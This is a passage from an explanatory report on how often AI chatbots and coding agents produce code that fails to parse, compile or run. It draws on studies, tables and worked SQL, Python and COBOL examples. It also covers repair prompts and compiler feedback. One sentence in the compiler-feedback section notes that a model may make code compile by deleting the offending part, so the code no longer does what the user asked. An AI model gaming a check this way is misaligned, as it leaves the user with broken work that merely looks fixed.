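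| C++ | Cppcheck | 7,788 | 9.4% | Header file not found, 41.1% |
| C# | Roslyn | 6,261 | not listed | Type or namespace not found, 49.2% |
| Java | PMD | 6,922 | not listed | Required comment, 75.9% |

These figures overstate how much of the code was invalid because, as in Yang and colleagues' study of human snippets, the checkers judged fragments on their own. This C# method is correct inside a class:

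```csharp
public int Add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

The C# snippet does not compile on its own. Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, reports that the modifier `public` is not valid where it appears. Errors of this kind occurred in 17.7% of the C# snippets.

The JavaScript figures depend heavily on ESLint's settings. Unless the settings specify that the code is for a web browser, ESLint reports `document` as undefined, although every browser provides it. Unexpected angle brackets were the most frequent cause of JavaScript syntax errors and appeared in 5.8% of snippets, or about 40% of those with a syntax error. Many of these snippets were probably written for React, a popular library for building web pages, which lets programmers put HTML-like tags in their code:

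```jsx
const title = <h1>Orders</h1>;
```

This is normal in a React project, but ESLint stops at the first `<` unless the user has switched on support for such tags.

CodeChat describes the C++ result as missing `#include` lines, which tell the compiler what other files to read. However, Cppcheck gives this message when the code has an `#include` line but Cppcheck cannot find the header file it names on the machine. Cppcheck does not need the standard headers, according to the same message. Most of the 41.1% therefore probably had nothing wrong with them.

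The checkers also miss some invalid code. PMD checks Java code for poor style and risky practices but does not compile it, so a call to a nonexistent method can pass. The Java results therefore show almost nothing about invalid code.

For comparison, the CodeChat paper cites syntax-error rates for code written by people: 26.0% for Python in Jupyter notebooks, 20.0% for C and C++ on Stack Overflow and 1.9% for JavaScript on Stack Overflow. The chatbots had lower error rates in Python and in C and C++, but a much higher rate in JavaScript. These comparisons call for caution, because notebooks often contain commands such as `!pip install pandas`, which work in a notebook but are not valid Python, and the React tags may explain much of the gap in JavaScript.

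### Errors over five turns

To see whether code improves during a conversation, the researchers had to separate repairs from new tasks. They used C4, a model trained to recognize pieces of code that are similar in structure or do the same job. If C4 found the code in two consecutive replies similar enough, they treated both replies as work on one task, and otherwise they treated the second as the start of a new task. By this measure, at least the first two replies addressed the same task in 79.4% of the multi-turn conversations. The method may miss some good repairs, because code that replaces a failed approach with a different one can look like a new task.

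Among conversations of at least five turns, the share with an undefined variable in their Python code rose from 23.5% at the first turn to 32.8% at the fifth. The share with import errors, which Pylint reports when it cannot find a module that the code imports, fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. Both changes were statistically significant. The CodeChat paper suggests that the models lost track of variables and that missing imports were gradually filled in.

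There is another explanation for both changes, which is that later replies contained less of the program. Suppose that the first reply is this:

```python
import numpy as np

def average(prices):
    return np.mean(prices)
```

Suppose a chatbot's first reply imports NumPy as `np`, and the user then asks for a change and gets back only the function. Pylint will report `np` as undefined in the second reply, even though the function works in the user's file, which still has the import. If NumPy was not installed on the researchers' machine, the first reply would have counted as an import error and the second would not. A shift from whole programs to fragments would therefore raise the figure for undefined variables and lower the figure for import errors, without any change in the quality of the code. The suggestion about imports also fits Pylint's messages poorly, because Pylint reports a forgotten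 import as an undefined variable, not an import error.

The data don't show how much of the rise each explanation accounts for. To find out, someone would have to merge every fragment into the code from earlier turns and check the result.

In JavaScript, C++ and C#, the most frequent problems did not change significantly over the five turns. C++ syntax errors rose from 4.2% to 8.1%, but this could be chance. In Java, some missing comments were added, but comments do not affect whether code compiles. Long conversations overrepresent code that was hard to fix, because people whose code worked after one or two turns had less reason to continue.

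### Prompts that came before a repair

The researchers then looked for conversations in which one reply had a syntax error and the next had none. They found 788 in Python, JavaScript and C++, and drew a random sample of 267. Two people independently labelled the prompt between the two replies, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.90).

Nine of the labels came from *Prompt Engineering or Fine-Tuning* (2023), a study in which 37 students and professionals worked on short tasks with GPT-4. These include guiding questions, such as "Is the generated code executable?", and specific instructions, such as "remove the import statements". CodeChat's creators added two labels, one for requests for the full code and one for prompts that change the goal.

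| Prompt type | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the mistake and asking for a fix | 61 | 22.8% |
| Asking guiding questions | 45 | 16.9% |
| Giving specific instructions | 44 | 16.5% |
| Asking for improvements | 37 | 13.9% |
| Asking for the full code | 29 | 10.9% |
| Giving more context | 19 | 7.1% |
| Asking for a fuller explanation of the code | 12 | 4.5% |
| Changing the goal | 8 | 3.0% |
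| Asking for examples | 6 | 2.2% |
| Asking for another version | 3 | 1.1% |
| Asking the chatbot to check its answer | 3 | 1.1% |

A later sample of 383 cases, from the enlarged dataset, had the same type in first place.

The sample contains only successful repairs, so it cannot show whether naming the error works best. The table counts the repairs that followed each type of prompt but not the failed attempts. Suppose that 610 users had named their error and 61 of them got clean code, while 58 had asked for the full code and 29 of them got clean code. The table would have the same figures in those two rows, although the success rate would be 10% for naming the error and 50% for asking for the full code.

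Adding the failures would help, but users also choose their prompts to suit the problem. A user who gets a clear error message can name the error in the prompt, and errors with clear messages may be easier to fix anyway. A fair test would assign a type of prompt at random to each broken reply and compare how often each type led to working code.

The syntax error can also disappear without a repair. In the eight cases where the user changed the goal, the new code may not have contained the old mistake. When a user asks for the full code, the chatbot may put a correct fragment back into its program, so the checker no longer reports an error. The researchers checked only that the syntax error was gone, so even a repaired program may not work correctly.

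### Conversations shared on GitHub

In May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share a conversation through a link. Programmers started pasting these links on GitHub, where many developers keep their projects' code and discuss bugs and requests in threads called issues. The links let researchers compare a conversation with what happened to the project afterwards.

*DevGPT* (Xiao, Treude and colleagues, 2023) collected 4,733 such links from GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News between July and October 2023. The conversations contained 29,778 prompts and replies. The same link often appeared in several places, so only 3,794 were unique. *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) used the collection after removing duplicates and chats unrelated to software. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection of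 2,547 conversations, most of which have one to three turns.

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, judged 686 conversations from GitHub issues between January 2023 and April 2024. They counted a conversation as helpful if people in the thread praised it, reacted with a friendly emoji, built on its ideas or used its code. By this standard 428 were helpful (62%) and 258 were not. They then looked for complaints about the unhelpful ones:

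| Complaint in the thread | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 54 |
| Incomplete or too general | 39 |
| Irrelevant or outdated | 19 |
| Unclear | 14 |
| Hallucinated | 11 |
| None | 121 |

Of the 686 conversations, 1.6% contained hallucinated answers, often with nonexistent methods, and 2.8% contained irrelevant or outdated ones. The true rates must be higher, because Ehsani and colleagues recorded a fault only if someone mentioned it in the thread, and a programmer who spots an invented method before sharing a conversation has little reason to share it. Some of the 54 incorrect answers may also contain invented methods. The 2.8% figure combines outdated code with answers to the wrong question, so it does not show how often chatbots used removed calls.

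The 62% is also uncertain because some answers counted as unhelpful may have helped someone who never said so. In 103 conversations with code, nobody in the thread indicated that the answer was useful. A code-comparison program found a match in the project for only two of them, and the researchers counted the rest as unhelpful.

Unlike the sample of CodeChat repairs, this one includes failures, so successful prompts can be compared with unsuccessful ones. Prompts in helpful conversations had fewer words and contained more but shorter pieces of code. Error messages were slightly more common in helpful conversations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ehsani and colleagues nevertheless list error messages among the features of helpful prompts. An error message usually means that something has already failed, so the number of messages partly reflects how much trouble the user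 was in. Ehsani and colleagues also noticed that unhelpful conversations often included code and error messages that the developer had pasted without an explanation or a request.

Das, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, measured how much of ChatGPT's code reached the projects. They examined 360 issues that had both a shared ChatGPT conversation and at least one commit, which is a recorded change to a project's files. ChatGPT's code appeared in the commits for 46 of these issues (12.8%). Developers changed nothing except spacing or comments in 21 of the 46 (5.8% of all 360), changed names or values in 9, and added, removed or altered statements in 16.

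Brainstorming was the most common use of ChatGPT in the conversations that Das and colleagues examined by hand, and it often produced no code. Their comparison program also ignored any match shorter than 50 tokens, so it would have missed an exact copy of a short repair, such as replacing `df1.append(df2)` with `pd.concat([df1, df2])`. The 87% figure therefore does not mean that 87% of the code was bad. About 70% of the 46 cases involved improving existing code, not writing something new.

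Das and colleagues found ChatGPT code in the commits for 17.7% of issues with GPT-3.5 conversations and 5% of those with GPT-4 conversations. They conclude that GPT-4 was no more reliable than GPT-3.5. But only paying users had access to GPT-4 for most of this period, and they may have asked harder questions or wanted advice instead of code. How often people use code is also a poor measure of whether it runs.

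### From an error message to working code

In one of the helpful conversations that Ehsani and colleagues describe, a developer used ChatGPT to adjust a feature of an application. The first script failed, and the developer reported that the library had no constant with the name ChatGPT had used. A later version ran and was "very close", but it moved the left keyboard arrow, which the developer had not wanted. The script worked after more feedback of this kind.

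The published account leaves out the code, but a made-up example can show the same two stages. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that counts the days until a date, and receives this:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def days_until(text):
    due = datetime.parse(text)
    return (due - datetime.now()).days
```

The function stops with `AttributeError: type object 'datetime.datetime' has no attribute 'parse'`. The chatbot may have mixed up Python with C#, which has a `DateTime.Parse` method. The user pastes the whole error message, adds that the dates look like `2026-12-24`, and asks for a method that exists in Python. The chatbot replaces `parse` with `fromisoformat`, which reads dates in that format.

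The function now runs, but on the afternoon of December 23 it returns 0 instead of 1. Python reads `2026-12-24` as midnight at the start of that day, which is only a few hours away, and `.days` counts complete days. There is no error message to paste this time. The user has to report the date, the result and the expected result, and with that information the chatbot can compare dates instead of times:

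```python
from datetime import date

def days_until(text):
    return (date.fromisoformat(text) - date.today()).days
```

Both follow-up prompts in this example would count as naming the mistake and asking for a fix. CodeChat's sample would include neither, because the code had no syntax error at either stage. The name `datetime.parse` does not exist, but it follows Python's grammar. The table of prompt types therefore does not cover nonexistent names or wrong results.

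### One invented function after another

A chatbot can also respond to an error by inventing something else. None of the GitHub studies prints such an exchange in full, so the following example is made up too. A user asks for a PostgreSQL query that counts the weekdays in December 2026, and the chatbot writes this:

```sql
SELECT business_days('2026-12-01', '2026-12-31');
```

PostgreSQL has no such function, and answers `function business_days(unknown, unknown) does not exist`. It also prints a hint that the user might need to add type casts, which tell the database what kind of value each argument is. Casts can't help when the function itself is missing, but the chatbot follows the hint:

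```sql
SELECT business_days('2026-12-01'::date, '2026-12-31'::date);
```

The new error, `function business_days(date, date) does not exist`, differs only in the types. The user points out that the problem is the function itself. The chatbot apologizes and offers `networkdays`, which exists in Excel but not in PostgreSQL, so the third query also fails.

Each reply changes the name or the arguments and keeps the assumption that PostgreSQL has a ready-made function for the job. The user can test that assumption by typing `\df *days*` in psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, which lists every function with "days" in its name. In a standard installation the list includes `justify_days`, which converts 30-day periods into months, but nothing that counts weekdays. A better prompt would therefore tell the chatbot that no such function exists and ask it to build the count from functions in PostgreSQL's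 manual. This query works:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM generate_series(date '2026-12-01', date '2026-12-31',
                     interval '1 day') AS d
WHERE extract(isodow FROM d) < 6;
```

The code generates every day of the month, keeps those with weekday numbers 1 to 5 (Monday to Friday), and returns 23. The count includes Christmas Day, so a user who wants only working days also needs a table of holidays.

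CodeChat gives a rough idea of how often chatbots keep giving incorrect answers. The study examined 300 conversations about AI tools for business, the topic with the most turns, and looked at every run of three consecutive follow-up prompts. In 1.9% of these runs, all three prompts responded to an incorrect answer. The figure covers errors of every kind but only one topic, and it excludes users who gave up after the first or second failure.

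### Repair with coding agents

Coding agents can test their own code, but people still correct them often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with agents, mostly Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits.

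The second figure is a share of code and the 12.8% for ChatGPT is a share of issues, so they are not directly comparable, although the second figure looks far better. An agent also writes directly into the project's files, whereas a ChatGPT user had to copy the code there. Neither agent figure measures invalid code, since a user may delete a working function because the plan has changed, and a request such as "use a shorter name" also counts as a correction. Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the objections and do not report how many were about code that failed to run.

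In long conversations, a repair can also break something that worked before, as it did for the people who built an online shop with ChatGPT in Hyun and colleagues' experiment. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) finds that most failures of this kind come from conflicts between new code and earlier requirements. Checks that are too strict are one of the two main causes. For example, `days_until` returns a negative number for a date in the past, which a program might use to list overdue bills. If the user later asks the chatbot to reject invalid dates, it might add these lines, with `days` as the result of the subtraction:

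```python
if days < 0:
    raise ValueError("The date is in the past")
```

The function would then reject every overdue bill. The study recommends rerunning the tests from earlier turns after each change and, if one fails, going back to the last version that passed before asking the chatbot again. A single test checking that yesterday's date returns -1 would catch this mistake.

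## Tests with compilers and query parsers

Compilers and query parsers can check thousands of generated programs automatically. In widely used programming languages, about 3% or less of the code written by good models from 2025 failed to compile. Failure rates were far higher for COBOL and for some query languages, especially when the model did not have the names in the database. The models in these tests are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer such errors.

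### Five common languages

*Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025) tested six models on 944 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model had one attempt at each problem in each of five languages. The prompt included examples and the first lines of the solution, and LeetCode compiled and tested the code. No model had a compile-time error in Python or JavaScript, and every model had more in Go than in any other language.

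Zhang and Kothari attribute the zeros to the forgiving syntax of Python and JavaScript and the amount of training text. A simpler explanation is that LeetCode has no separate compile step for these languages and reports even a missing bracket in Python as a runtime error. The table therefore gives runtime errors for both languages. These figures include ordinary crashes, such as division by zero, so they are upper limits for parse errors and nonexistent names.

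| Model | C++, compile | Java, compile | Go, compile | Python, runtime | JavaScript, runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

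Go's compiler rejects some code that other languages allow. This function never uses `count`:

```go
func sum(nums []int) int {
    total := 0
    count := 0
    for _, n := range nums {
        total += n
    }
    return total
}
```

Go's compiler rejects code with an unused local variable, giving an error such as `declared and not used: count`. Python and Java allow unused variables. Zhang and Kothari mention Go's strict rules and a shortage of good Go code in the training text as possible causes of its higher rate of invalid code.

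Wrong answers were much more common than compile errors. GPT-4.1's Go code failed to compile for 2.1% of the problems and gave a wrong answer for 10.2%.

### Kinds of compile error

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, August 2026) examined 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them for 1,651 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 52,669 did not compile, including 23,416 in Rust.

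Nogueira and colleagues report only shares of the failures, but their figures allow a rough upper limit on the failure rate. With the plain prompt, each model wrote five solutions to each problem, or 8,255 programs per language. GPT-4.1-mini's C++ programs received 347 labels for compile errors. Every program that failed to compile received at least one label, so at most about 4% of the model's first attempts in C++ failed to compile. The same calculation gives a limit of 30% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. For gpt-oss:120b, a newer model that they added later, the limit is about 1% if it also wrote five solutions per problem.

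Missing imports made up 57% of the C++ labels overall, but 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 1% of gpt-oss:120b's. One program, for example, used the type `uint32_t` without the line `#include <cstdint>`. Some older compilers accept this because their `<iostream>` header includes `<cstdint>`.

Incompatible types was the most common label in both Java and Rust, at 43% in each. One Java program applied the `%` operator to a `BigInteger`, a type for very large whole numbers that has a `mod` method instead. Another 17% of the Rust labels concerned ownership, Rust's rules about which part of a program may use or change a piece of data.

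These labels give little information about parse errors. Nogueira and colleagues dropped "syntax error" from their list of categories because it overlapped with others, and "missing delimiters" because it was too detailed. A missing bracket would presumably count as "other", which made up 1.6 to 3.6% of the labels. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4.1-mini assigned the labels and often missed that category.

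Among the programs that compiled but crashed, the faults that showed up depended partly on the language. Numbers too large for their type caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but about 4 to 5% in the other languages. Rust's debug mode checks for this overflow and stops the program, whereas C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number.

### COBOL

COBOL dates from the late 1950s and still runs many banking and government systems, but little COBOL code is public. *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 146 COBOL tasks. On the first attempt, 41.8% of GPT-4o's programs compiled. A model trained for COBOL, mAInframer-34B, reached 74.7%, but only 10.3% of its programs passed the tests.

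Misused built-in functions caused 17% of the compile errors. One program used this line to find the remainder after dividing by 2:

```cobol
COMPUTE WS-REMAINDER = WS-N MOD 2
```

Several other languages put `MOD` between the two numbers, but COBOL requires a function call:

```cobol
COMPUTE WS-REMAINDER = FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)
```

The compiler's message, "syntax error, unexpected Identifier", does not mention functions, because the compiler reads `MOD` as a misplaced variable name.

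The largest group of errors, at 35%, concerned program structure. For example, one program declared its `LINKAGE SECTION`, which lists the data it receives from other programs, at line 24 and again at line 35. The compiler reported the error at line 41, where the next part of the program began. The test may have encouraged this mistake. In its template, the `LINKAGE SECTION` comes first and the model has to continue with the `WORKING-STORAGE SECTION`. COBOL programs normally have them in the opposite order, so a model following that order would write a second `LINKAGE SECTION`.

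Dau and colleagues take their figures for human errors from a 1974 study. They conclude that only language models misuse built-in functions or leave out block endings such as `END-IF`. Programmers in 1974 could not have made either mistake, because COBOL gained `END-IF` in its 1985 standard and built-in functions in 1989.

### SQL dialects

*BIRD-Persona*, a November 2026 test of data-analysis code, reports that 16.4% of the SQL queries from Gemma-4-26B failed to run, most commonly because of parse errors and nonexistent columns. The model's pandas code failed 9.8% of the time. Gemma-4-26B was the only model in the test with a higher error rate in SQL than in pandas.

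Most of the incorrect SQL queries that models write still run. *PolySQL* (2026) tested 16 models on six dialects, and on average about 36 to 40% of the queries for Snowflake, BigQuery, MySQL and PostgreSQL gave the right result. Dialect-specific syntax or functions accounted for 7.7% of the errors it classified.

The number of queries that fail also depends on how strict the database is. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) ran the same generated queries on two databases and got 68 errors from MySQL and 117 from PostgreSQL. When a query divides by zero, MySQL returns an empty value (`NULL`), whereas PostgreSQL reports an error. PostgreSQL also rejects some comparisons between different data types that MySQL permits. The comparison doesn't measure how well the model writes PostgreSQL queries when asked for them.

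Capital letters caused some of the PostgreSQL errors. PostgreSQL converts names to lower case unless they are in double quotes. If a table has a column named `CustomerId`, this query fails with `column "customerid" does not exist`:

```sql
SELECT CustomerId FROM orders;
```

The column exists, and `SELECT "CustomerId" FROM orders;` returns it, but a respondent who sees only the error message could easily conclude that the chatbot invented the name.

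A benchmark's reference answers can contain invalid code. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) checked pairs of queries from PARROT, a benchmark for translating between SQL dialects. Some of the MySQL translations still used `TOTAL`, an SQLite function that adds up numbers and returns 0 if there are none. MySQL has no such function, so the translation should have used `COALESCE(SUM(...), 0.0)`. Of the PostgreSQL translations found to be wrong, 83% failed to run. Most of the faulty MySQL translations ran but behaved differently from the original queries.

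In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ExeSQL, a model tuned for the MySQL dialect, on features that differ between databases. On Oracle, 95 to 100% of its queries failed to run, depending on the feature. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, 38 to 62% ran but did something other than what the user had asked, which the paper calls semantic drift.

### From a rejected query to a correct one

The *Dial* paper describes several differences between MySQL and Oracle, and a single query can run into three of them. Suppose someone asks for the full names of the five newest customers in an Oracle 19c database, and the chatbot writes this:

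```sql
SELECT CONCAT(first_name, ' ', last_name) AS full_name
FROM customers
ORDER BY created_at DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

This query works in MySQL. Oracle's parser stops with `ORA-00933: SQL command not properly ended`, because Oracle does not support `LIMIT`. The user replaces the last line with `FETCH FIRST 5 ROWS ONLY;` and gets a new error, `ORA-00909: invalid number of arguments`. In this version of Oracle, `CONCAT` takes only two arguments, and the query has three. Oracle did not report this the first time because it checks function arguments only after the parser has accepted the whole query.

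The user then joins the names with the `||` operator, and the query runs. It may still return the wrong customers. When sorting from newest to oldest, Oracle puts rows without a date first, while MySQL puts them last. If five customers have no date, they fill the whole list. This version corrects all three problems:

```sql
SELECT first_name || ' ' || last_name AS full_name
FROM customers
ORDER BY created_at DESC NULLS LAST
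FETCH FIRST 5 ROWS ONLY;
```

*Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) describes a failed query for Joern, a tool that finds security holes in code and has its own query language. The query, written by a model, did not parse. After the researchers corrected the syntax by hand, it failed again because the model had written `assignment` where Joern expects `<operator>.assignment`.

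### KQL

Security analysts use KQL, the Kusto Query Language, to search logs in Microsoft's products. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 230 requests for KQL queries. Microsoft's parser checked the grammar of each query and then whether every column existed in the tables the query named. A KQL database rejects a query that fails either check.

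The models first worked from the request alone. In a second test, they also received a list of relevant tables and columns, instructions and two examples, and a program repaired some of the remaining errors. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Parsed, request alone | Valid names, request alone | Parsed, with help | Valid names, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 93.0% | 86.1% |
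| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 27.4% | 96.1% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.3% | 28.2% | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4 | 84.5% | 2.9% | 69.4% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 81.0% | 2.7% | 86.2% | 71.0% |

Of the KQL queries GPT-5 wrote without help, 30% were invalid, about 10% because of parse errors and 20% because of invalid names. GPT-5 made more parse errors than GPT-4o but got far more column names right, possibly because the tables belong to Microsoft Defender and Microsoft publishes their columns. GPT-5 would probably do worse on a company's private tables.

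*NL2KQL* (Tang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of teaching the grammar from that of supplying table and column names. Given only the request, GPT-4 wrote queries that parsed 74.9% of the time and had valid names 12.3% of the time. Adding a guide to KQL raised the parsing rate to 95.0% but the rate of valid names only to 25.2%. The full system, which also supplied the tables, columns and examples and repaired faulty names, raised the rate of valid names to 97.2%.

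Some of the parse errors in Muzammil and colleagues' test would not have affected a person using a chat window. Stray formatting marks were the most common kind of parse error in DeepSeek Coder's output, at 28.6%. Chatbots put these marks around code to separate it from text, and a person copying the query would normally leave them out.

Other errors were real mistakes in KQL. DeepSeek Coder wrote a query for phishing emails that used `has_any` like a function, although it belongs between the column and the values. The first of these lines has the same fault, and the second is correct:

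```text
| where has_any(ThreatTypes, "Phish", "Phishing")
| where ThreatTypes has_any ("Phish", "Phishing")
```

The model's query also left out a condition that the request had specified, so moving `has_any` would have made it valid but not correct.

### PromQL, SPARQL and Cypher

Some query languages, such as PromQL in the monitoring system Prometheus, accept names that do not exist, so a high parse rate is little evidence that the names are right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PromCopilot*, asked GPT-4-Turbo for 230 PromQL queries. Of these, 86.1% passed Prometheus's syntax check, but only 28.3% used the right metrics (the named measurements that Prometheus stores), and 2.6% were fully correct. When the researchers' tool supplied the metric names and a description of the monitored system, 69.1% were correct.

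If a query uses an unknown metric, Prometheus returns an empty result without an error. If an engineer used such a query to alert them when a server runs out of memory, the alert would not go off.

SPARQL has the same weakness, as the DBpedia example showed. Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j, has it too. `MATCH (p:Persn) RETURN p` returns no rows if the correct label is `Person`, although Neo4j may add a warning. For all three languages, a test has to compare the names in a query with those in the database or check the results.

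### Compiler feedback

A program can automatically pass the compiler's error message back to the model. In January 2026, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi tested this with 16 models and 699 tasks in C (*From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, 2026). The model wrote a program, and the test software extracted the code and compiled it with gcc, a widely used C compiler. If compilation failed, the software sent the model its program and the error message and asked it to fix the code. This continued until the program compiled or the model had used its five attempts.

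Every model improved, but by very different amounts. The share of programs that compiled rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3 and from 18.0% to 97.4% for the small version of Qwen 3, but only from 32.9% to 38.2% for the smallest Gemma 3. Most of the gain came in the first few attempts.

Kjellberg and colleagues also report that syntax errors fell by 75.5% and undefined references by 86.8%. These figures cover only the tasks on which the compiler helped most, so they overstate the average effect. An undefined reference can be a call to a nonexistent function, but about two thirds of these errors came from programs without a `main` function, where every ordinary C program starts. The 86.8% drop therefore reveals little about calls to invented functions.

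Some of the improvement may have come from a change in the prompt rather than from the error messages. The first prompt asked for code only, while the repair prompt asked for code in a marked block, which helped the test software find it. The small Qwen 3's second replies differed from its first by an average of 338 lines, which suggests that many of the first replies were mostly text.

Dau and colleagues' COBOL test separates the effect of compiler messages from the effect of a second try. In one version, the models tried to improve their programs without seeing the messages. In the other, they received the messages and had up to three rounds of repair. GPT-4o did the repairs for mAInframer in the second version because mAInframer does not follow instructions well.

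| Model | Compiled at first | Compiled after retrying without messages | Compiled after retrying with messages | Passed tests at first | Passed tests after messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 15.1% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 31.9% | 37.7% | 55.2% | 9.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 43.2% | 64.4% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 54.8% | 95.9% | 16.4% | 29.5% |
| mAInframer-34B | 74.7% | 74.7% | 97.9% | 10.3% | 11.7% |

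For GPT-4o, retrying alone added 13 percentage points and error messages added another 41, which is good evidence that real error messages help a capable model. GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same kind of message.

Most of the repaired programs still gave wrong results. With the messages, the share of GPT-4o's programs that compiled rose by 54 percentage points, but the share that passed the tests rose by only 13, so about a quarter of the programs that the loop made valid were also correct. Kjellberg and colleagues checked three of their C tasks by hand for all 16 models, and the number of correct programs rose from 12 to 16 out of 48.

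In Nogueira and colleagues' study, feedback removed about 80% of missing-import errors but only about 66% of type errors and Rust ownership errors. A missing import usually needs one extra line, while a type error may require changes wherever the program uses the value. The errors that remained after COBOL repairs were mostly in program structure, built-in functions and unfinished blocks.

Vague error messages also make repair harder. In *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model*, Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) worked with a specialized language for describing how machines should behave. Its software often gives unclear or misleading errors, so they gave the large language model grammar rules and examples of typical mistakes along with the error message.

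A model can also make code compile by removing or changing the part that caused the error in a way that no longer does what the user wanted. *Dial*, Zhang and colleagues' system for SQL dialects, guards against this by comparing each repaired query with a plan of what the user asked for.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

Grammar-constrained decoding, the method SynCode uses, prevents parse errors while the model is writing. At each step, a parser reads the unfinished code and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid program. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token as usual.

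Suppose a model has written `COMPUTE WS-REMAINDER = WS-N` and is about to make the `MOD` mistake. With made-up probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Probability before | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MOD` | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| `/` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.50 |
| `-` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.33 |
| `+` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.17 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.30, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.30. The parse error can no longer occur, but the most likely continuation is now `WS-N / 2`, which compiles and calculates half the number instead of the remainder. The correct expression starts with `FUNCTION`, which the model cannot go back and insert.

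PICARD, a 2021 system for SQL, reduces this problem by developing several versions of the query at once, a method called beam search. If one version has no valid continuation, the system can continue with another that started differently. A COBOL system that worked this way could drop the version with `WS-N MOD` and keep one that began with `FUNCTION MOD(`.

As with SynCode, the grammar alone cannot exclude nonexistent names. COBOL's grammar allows either `WS-N` or `WS-M` after the equals sign, even if the program never declares `WS-M`. The software also needs a list of the names that exist, such as the tables and columns in a query's database, which PICARD can check, or the functions in the installed version of a library.

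Type constraints can also exclude names that exist but don't fit the context. Suppose a model writing Java has reached `int n = name.`, where `name` is text and `n` must be a whole number. The grammar allows any method name next. A type-aware checker can exclude `size`, because Java's text type has no `size` method, and allow `length`. It also has to allow `trim`, which returns text, because the model might continue with `name.trim().length()`. But it must then stop the model from ending the statement after `trim()`.

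This kind of check would have blocked GPT-3.5's call to a nonexistent `PrintWriter` constructor. It is harder to apply in Python, where programs often do not declare types. If the checker cannot determine that `df` is a DataFrame, it cannot check whether `df.append` exists.

People using an ordinary chat window cannot add these constraints themselves, because the constraints change how the software running the model picks each token.

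### Code that agents cannot test

Coding agents can compile their code and fix compiler errors before anyone sees it. An agent with a C compiler will usually find and add a missing header, so the user has no reason to ask about it on a forum.

An agent cannot test code on a system it cannot reach. A programmer may want a query for an Oracle database that only the company's staff can use, or a program for a mainframe that the agent has no access to. The programmer then receives untested code, which is as likely to contain errors as any first attempt. First-attempt error rates were highest for COBOL and for queries written without a list of tables and columns, so forum questions about invalid code will probably be increasingly about such systems.

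Respondents usually cannot access the asker's system either. They can ask for the product's version and the table definitions, which the model may not have had. They should also read past the first error, because the database may not have checked the rest of the query. In the Oracle example, `LIMIT` was a clue that the chatbot had written for MySQL, and a respondent who noticed it could have corrected `CONCAT` and the sort order in the same reply.

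## Tests of deprecated and removed library calls

Deprecated calls usually compile and pass tests, since they keep working until the library's maintainers remove them. In a 2024 experiment, seven language models used the deprecated call in 25 to 37% of the completions that contained either that call or its replacement. Models from 2026 handle recent library versions better, but they still make more mistakes with calls that have changed than with calls that haven't.

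Deprecated calls keep working for very different lengths of time. In *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, He and Xiao (2026) collected 830 deprecated calls from 33 libraries and ran each one on successive releases. About 69% still ran after the maintainers had announced the deprecation, as pandas' `append` did for over a year. The rest stopped working without a warning period. By August 2025, at least two thirds of the 830 had stopped working.

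### What the 37.4% figure measures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and pandas, and listed deprecated calls with their official replacements. They then searched public code for functions that used either call, which left them with 145 pairs of calls, 9,022 functions that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement.

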